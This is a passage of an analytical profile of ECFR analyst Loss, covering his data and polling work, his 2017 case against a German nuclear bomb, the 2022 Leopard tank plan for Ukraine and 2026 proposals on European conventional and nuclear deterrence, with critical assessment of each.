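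The team held 21 confidential interviews with experts and policymakers from these countries in November and December 2023. That is fewer than two per country, enough to pick up complaints about Europe but not to establish what a government thinks. The list of countries was also soon out of date, because the Emirates joined BRICS on 1 January 2024, less than two weeks after the last interview, and Indonesia joined a year later.

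### Loss's part in the work and in ECFR's polls

The author lists for these projects are alphabetical, so they don't show who did the most work. According to the author's note in the 2020 cohesion paper, Loss coordinated the data projects and looked for new ways to make complex data accessible. The Brussels Times called him the Solidarity Tracker's data manager and Puglierin its project leader. He also wrote about the results. In 2021, for example, he, Susi Dennison and Jenny Söderström used a survey of all 27 member states to argue that the EU was not split into two camps over climate policy.

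There is much less evidence connecting Loss with ECFR's polls of the general public. In late April 2020 ECFR commissioned a poll of more than 11,000 people in nine member states with about two thirds of the EU's population. Ivan Krastev and Mark Leonard wrote one report on the results, and Dennison and Zerka wrote another. Zerka, whom ECFR describes as a lead analyst of European public opinion, also wrote a later poll report, *Transatlantic twilight*, with Puglierin and Arturo Varvelli. Loss may have done uncredited work on charts or data, but no author list or method note credits him with designing or running a poll.

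Loss used the survey data in the 2020 cohesion paper, which cites the April poll. In that poll, 63 percent of respondents wanted more cooperation at EU level, while almost half (63 percent in Italy) did not think the EU had lived up to its responsibilities in the crisis. In *The interdependence of European solidarity, European cohesion and a European public sphere*, Puglierin (2020) discussed these results alongside the Solidarity Tracker and thanked Loss and Zerka for their ideas. She blamed much of the disappointment on national media that had paid little attention to help from other European countries.

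That is probably part of the explanation. But Italians could have known about all the masks and ventilators and still thought help came too late. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had apologised for the slow start. To separate the two explanations, a pollster would have had to ask people what help they knew about before asking whether it was enough.

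## Proposals on European defence and nuclear weapons

Loss took his first public position on defence policy in June 2017, before he worked at Livermore or ECFR, when he argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Germany should not build nuclear weapons. Nine years later, he and two ECFR colleagues proposed that Germany and several other countries prepare to build them quickly if their nuclear-armed allies failed them in a war with Russia. Much of his writing in between was about conventional forces and how much of the American role in Europe's defence Europeans could take over.

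### The 2017 essay against a German bomb

Donald Trump's election in November 2016 started the debate that Loss joined. Trump had called NATO obsolete during the campaign, and several German commentators concluded that Germany could no longer count on American nuclear protection. Maximilian Terhalle, a German political scientist then teaching in Britain, wanted Berlin to start work on its own deterrent without waiting for a clearer American policy or for a European arrangement built around British and French weapons. Berthold Kohler, an editor of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, thought Trump had already weakened American credibility, whatever he did in office, and called for higher defence spending, conscription and a nuclear capability.

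Loss (2017) answered that the German public would not accept a bomb. According to figures he cited, 93 percent favoured an international ban on nuclear weapons and 85 percent wanted the roughly 20 American warheads removed from the country. Germany had also renounced nuclear weapons three times: when it joined the Western European Union in 1954, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, and in the Two Plus Four Agreement of 1990, which settled the terms of reunification. Only North Korea had ever left the NPT. Loss asked why other countries should go without the bomb if one as rich and respected as Germany needed it.

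His practical argument is weaker. As Germany was closing its nuclear power stations, he wrote that rebuilding the full fuel cycle would take decades and that a credible deterrent would cost trillions of euros. But a weapons programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, not a fleet of power stations, and Germany has kept a commercial enrichment plant at Gronau, near the Dutch border. The plant makes reactor fuel under international inspection, so using it for weapons would openly breach the treaties. France spends around €7 billion a year on its nuclear forces. At that rate, a trillion euros would pay for the French arsenal for more than a century, and although starting from nothing would cost more, it would hardly cost that much more.

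Loss then asked what a German bomb would be for. He used the American political scientist Robert Art's list of the purposes of military force: deterrence, defence, compellence (making an adversary change its behaviour) and "swaggering" (pursuing prestige). Loss held that nuclear weapons serve defence and compellence only if someone detonates them, and he could not imagine a German government doing that, even against Russian troops advancing through Poland. His claim is too strict about compellence, since a threat to use the weapons may be enough.

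Loss asked whether Berlin would risk German cities to keep Riga, Tallinn and Vilnius free, much as Europeans had long asked whether Washington would risk American cities for them. He added that Terhalle had not explained why a German promise would be more credible than a French or British one. This is a good argument against a German nuclear umbrella over the Baltic states, but a weaker one against a German bomb meant only to deter an attack on Germany itself.

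### Tanks for Ukraine

In September 2022 Loss, Puglierin and Gustav Gressel, an ECFR specialist on the Russian and Ukrainian armed forces, proposed what they called the Leopard plan. They thought Ukraine needed modern tanks to retake territory. The German-made Leopard 2 was the obvious candidate because more than a dozen European armies used it, though none could easily spare enough. Under the plan, according to a summary on ECFR's website, each participating country would supply a share of the tanks needed. Germany would lead the consortium, and it had to take part in any case because other countries needed its permission to pass on their Leopards.

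Scholz hesitated for months. The Centre for European Reform's *Germany, Russia and Ukraine* gives several possible reasons, including a fear that Russia would respond to German tanks by attacking NATO, reluctance to act unless the United States also sent tanks, and a wish to keep better relations with Moscow possible. The Leopard plan addressed the worry about acting alone, because a consortium would have supplied the tanks. It only partly addressed the fear of escalation. Russia would have had no single supplier to punish, but the tanks would still have come from NATO countries.

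In late January 2023, Scholz agreed to send Leopard 2s and to let other countries do the same, as ECFR's *The Leopards are free* (2023) recounts. President Biden promised American Abrams tanks at the same time. Governments had done roughly what the plan proposed, but more than four months later and with American cover. Germany first pledged 14 tanks, and other countries added theirs in small batches. Ukrainian commanders wanted at least 70, enough for two battalions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *German and US Tanks Will Be Critical*. One of ECFR's press quotations, apparently from the plan's authors, describes a failure to find even 62 as a declaration of "strategic bankruptcy".

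The wait set back Ukraine's preparations. The Centre for European Reform cites an estimate by Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, that crews would need 7 to 11 weeks of preparation, and maintenance engineers much longer. Meanwhile, Russia was training the troops it had mobilised in 2022. ECFR's *Repair, replace, reimburse* adds that Europeans could have spent the previous 11 months repairing stored vehicles and rebuilding ammunition stocks, and now had to do everything at once. Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 failed to break through the Russian minefields. Earlier deliveries might have helped, but Ukraine was also short of aircraft, mine-clearing equipment and much else.

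Russia did not attack NATO over the tanks. This counts against the fear of escalation, though not decisively, because Scholz had waited until the Americans shared the risk.

In comments listed by ECFR, Loss traced some of the armed forces' troubles back to Merkel's years as chancellor, rather than blaming Scholz alone for the slow start of the *Zeitenwende*. In March 2025, when the Bundestag was about to exempt most defence spending from Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing, he welcomed the money but called it "only the first step", according to ECFR's summary of an article.

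### Replacing the American role

Later in 2025 Loss made the same argument about NATO, saying that Europeans had to learn to lead the alliance as well as spend more on it. In June 2026 he, Marta Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin turned this into a plan in the ECFR brief *Making defence European again*. They expect the risk of Russian aggression to be highest over the next five to seven years. They assume that Washington will tolerate or even welcome Europeans taking over most of its tasks, and set aside the possibility that it might obstruct this.

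Loss and his colleagues would start by having each of NATO's three Joint Force Commands also serve as the headquarters of a regional coalition. The commands are at Norfolk in Virginia, Brunssum in the Netherlands and Naples, and NATO members agreed in February 2026 that European officers would lead all three. Governments in each region would agree beforehand which forces and plans the commander could activate without asking them again.

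If Russia attacked a Baltic state and NATO's 32 members could not agree on a response, the coalition could start fighting at once under authority granted in advance. The EU's mutual defence clause would provide political backing, and member states further away would deliver ammunition and air defences they had already promised. NATO used such advance authority in the Cold War. Granting it would be difficult for Germany today, because the government generally needs the Bundestag's consent to send armed forces abroad. Loss and his colleagues say only in general terms that they do not mean to override civilian control.

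For the next five to seven years, Europeans would produce what equipment they could and buy the rest from allies, including the United States, above all air defence, precision missiles and reconnaissance. At the same time, they would begin developing their own command systems, reconnaissance satellites and communications networks, which will take a decade or more. The United States provides just under half of NATO's military strength, a share the allies have agreed to cut to 38 percent by 2029. But if the paper's assessments of the danger and the development times are correct, Europe will still depend on American satellites and software when the danger is greatest, though less than it would without the plan.

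They give no total cost for their proposals, which makes it hard to judge which parts governments should drop if they cannot afford everything. They do mention €150 billion in EU defence loans and a proposed €131 billion for defence and space in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, and they want more of the money to come as grants, because some of the countries that most need weapons can least afford more debt. For comparison, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, estimated in 2025 that replacing the American conventional forces committed to Europe would cost about $1 trillion, including 25 years of running costs.

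Another objection is political. The European Policy Centre's *Europe must not help Trump unravel NATO deterrence* urges Europeans not to redesign the alliance, and to show Russia that their quarrels with Washington have not created an opening. Loss and his colleagues reply in effect that they are keeping NATO's structure and making it usable when its members disagree. They accept that this involves some duplication. They say less about whether an American president might take a working European command as permission to leave NATO.

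Loss said little about autonomous weapons at ECFR and did not develop his 2019 argument about AI there. The 2026 brief says that drones and autonomous systems change combined-arms warfare, in which tanks, infantry and artillery fight together, but "do not make it obsolete". It recommends that European armies buy drones and defences against them in large numbers and work out how to use them with older equipment, because a brigade that finds the enemy earlier and from further away has an advantage. This is compatible with his doubts at Livermore, because a brigade's drones are useful even if they miss some of the enemy's vehicles.

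### French and British protection

Conventional forces do not address the threat that concerned Loss most in 2026. *The Bear With The Bomb* begins with Russia moving nuclear warheads to Belarus that May and with exercises involving 64,000 military personnel and more than 200 missile launchers. Loss and Westgaard argue that Russia is preparing to fight and win a limited nuclear war in Europe if it has to, and that its arsenal has already worked as a deterrent in Ukraine without being fired. Fear of escalation made Western leaders slow to send certain weapons and unwilling to send troops. The Leopard episode supports the point about slow weapons deliveries, though Scholz may have had other reasons to wait and eventually sent the tanks.

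*The dangerous logic of Europeanizing nuclear deterrence* (2026), published by the British network Rethinking Security, questions whether Russia's nuclear threats in Ukraine amount to a direct threat to NATO, and whether relying more on nuclear weapons would make Europe safer. In his other June brief, Loss counters that Moscow changed the nuclear balance first, by deploying weapons to Belarus and building bases for nuclear-capable systems near Finland and the Baltic states. That is a fair point about who started it, but it leaves open how Russia would respond to the next European step.

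ECFR's *Making defence European again* identifies three gaps. European defence ministries have few people who understand nuclear strategy. Overlapping arrangements with France, Britain and NATO could leave it unclear which countries they protect, and Russia might test those whose protection is in doubt. Europeans have also left managing escalation to the Americans. When someone asked a European general how NATO would reinforce the Baltic states if Russia blocked the land route from Poland, he answered, "we have Ramstein for that", meaning the American air base in Germany.

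For the first two problems, the authors would like France to join NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, at least as an observer. France has always stayed out of this committee, in which the other allies discuss nuclear policy. Failing that, the authors think Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland should hold formal nuclear talks and declare a shared responsibility for the security of the whole continent. To manage escalation, these countries should agree what their long-range conventional missiles are for, practise the decision to use them, and let commanders strike some targets in Russia without further approval once a war has begun. Political leaders would still have to approve strikes on more sensitive targets.

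That last safeguard matters because, as Loss argued in 2019, a state that fears for its nuclear weapons may become readier to fire them. Russian commanders might not know whether an incoming conventional missile was aimed at an ammunition depot or at nuclear forces. In *Europeanising NATO* (2026), Ellison and Tielemans object to the wider approach. They call American ideas such as flexible response, which means meeting an attack with graduated steps, illogical for smaller European governments concerned with defending their territory. Loss and his colleagues also reject imitating the United States, but their scheme for choosing among deep strikes has much in common with flexible response.

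Control over the weapons is a harder problem. The Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée* describes the policy of "forward deterrence" that President Macron announced on 2 March 2026, under which France would involve European partners more closely in its nuclear deterrence. Germany, Belgium and Poland said they were willing to take part and help pay, according to Bruegel's *Europe should build on France’s nuclear deterrent extension offer* (2026). The partners can help with planning and money, but a French president would still decide alone whether to fire. In the simple model of deterrence, *p*, the probability of retaliation, still depends largely on one person in Paris or London.

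Loss and his colleagues accept national control because Europe has no federal government that could take such a decision. To tie the nuclear powers to the front line, they want French and British troops in all three of NATO's regions. They cite the Cold War garrisons in West Berlin, which could not have held the city but made a nuclear response to an attack more likely. Such deployments would probably raise *p*, though a later president could withdraw the troops. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the French policy has to survive political change and still depends on NATO's American arrangements. Germans have particular reason to worry about political change because France elects a president in 2027. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *Franco-German Cooperation on Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Start Now* points out that the German government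 will want to know where the far-right Rassemblement National stands.

Another objection is cost. Brookings' *Reasonable sufficiency should guide Europe’s search for nuclear deterrence* favours restraint in nuclear spending so that Europeans can afford conventional forces, which it regards as their best defence against Russia. Loss and his colleagues want to spend on both, and they expect Europe to need at least a decade to acquire forces that can deter Russia without the United States. The Brookings argument is strongest for the years before then, when money that could buy ammunition and air defence would be going to nuclear weapons that were not yet ready.

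### What voters support

In a separate commentary, Loss argued that leaders should take confidence from voters' support for nuclear cooperation in Europe. ECFR's summary gives no figures, but several polls show similar support. In March 2025, 54 percent of Germans supported opening talks with France and Britain on a joint nuclear strategy, according to Defense News' *Most Germans want Europe to have its own nuclear umbrella* (2025). ECFR's *Home alone* (2026) reported that Europeans generally favoured an independent European deterrent. Hungary and Austria were the exceptions, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*. In a December 2025 poll in France, 64 percent supported sharing nuclear deterrence with Germany.

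These results don't necessarily reverse the German figures Loss cited in 2017, because the questions were different. Someone can want a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons and still want French protection while Russia has them. The closest comparison is a question about a German bomb. In March 2025, 64 percent of Germans rejected one, according to Defense News, so his 2017 point about public opposition still held for a national arsenal.

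It is also easy to support "a European deterrent" before anyone has said who would pay for it, where the weapons would go and which cities would be at risk. *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Seitz, 2026) argues that public opinion matters for deterrence, especially in democracies. Loss can reasonably use the polls to tell politicians that nuclear talks need not ruin them, but the polls are poor evidence of how voters would behave in a nuclear crisis.

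### Plan Z

Loss and his colleagues end their nuclear proposals with a "plan Z" for a scenario in which Russia uses a nuclear weapon, Washington responds timidly, and Paris and London hesitate to act alone. Germany, Poland, Sweden, Ukraine and others would share certain nuclear knowledge and technology, within the law and international safeguards, so that they could build weapons quickly if the worst happened. The prospect of another half-dozen nuclear-armed neighbours is meant to make Russia reconsider before using a nuclear weapon.

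Much of the difference from 2017 comes from changed circumstances. Russia had invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats, and Trump had returned to office and demanded allied territory. The debate had also shifted. In February 2026, *Mind the Deterrence Gap*, by an expert panel called the European Nuclear Study Group, included new national arsenals among five options. In September, RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing* reported that German troops would join a French nuclear exercise for the first time. Loss still preferred French and British protection to a German bomb, and still saw legal, technical and political barriers to building one.

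Loss's view of a German bomb had also changed. In 2017 he wrote that it had no strategic utility, whereas Plan Z works only if a German bomb, or the prospect of one, would affect Russian decisions. He wrote the brief with two others, so the wording may be a compromise, but he put his name to a proposal that his earlier argument would have ruled out.

His earlier objections also apply to it. Germany could not build a weapon quickly unless the 2017 estimate that rebuilding the fuel cycle would take decades was too pessimistic. Even with enriched uranium, the coalition would need working warheads and a way to deliver them, during a war in which Russia had already used nuclear weapons and would have good reason to bomb the factories.

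The phrase "without crossing legal thresholds" might suggest more freedom than the law allows. The NPT forbids its non-nuclear members to seek or receive help in making nuclear weapons, which limits what they could share. A member can leave the treaty with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Two Plus Four Agreement has no exit clause, so Germany would face an obstacle that Poland and Sweden would not.

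Other governments might react to preparations for a German bomb before one is built. Van Hooft (2026) notes in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that China, Russia and countries in the Global South already criticise American nuclear guarantees for undermining the non-proliferation regime. A group of countries openly preparing to leave that regime would greatly strengthen their criticism. Loss and his colleagues answer that their other proposals are meant to keep Europe from needing plan Z. That may be true for Europe, but a government in Asia or the Middle East could copy the preparations without a French or British nuclear umbrella to make them unnecessary.
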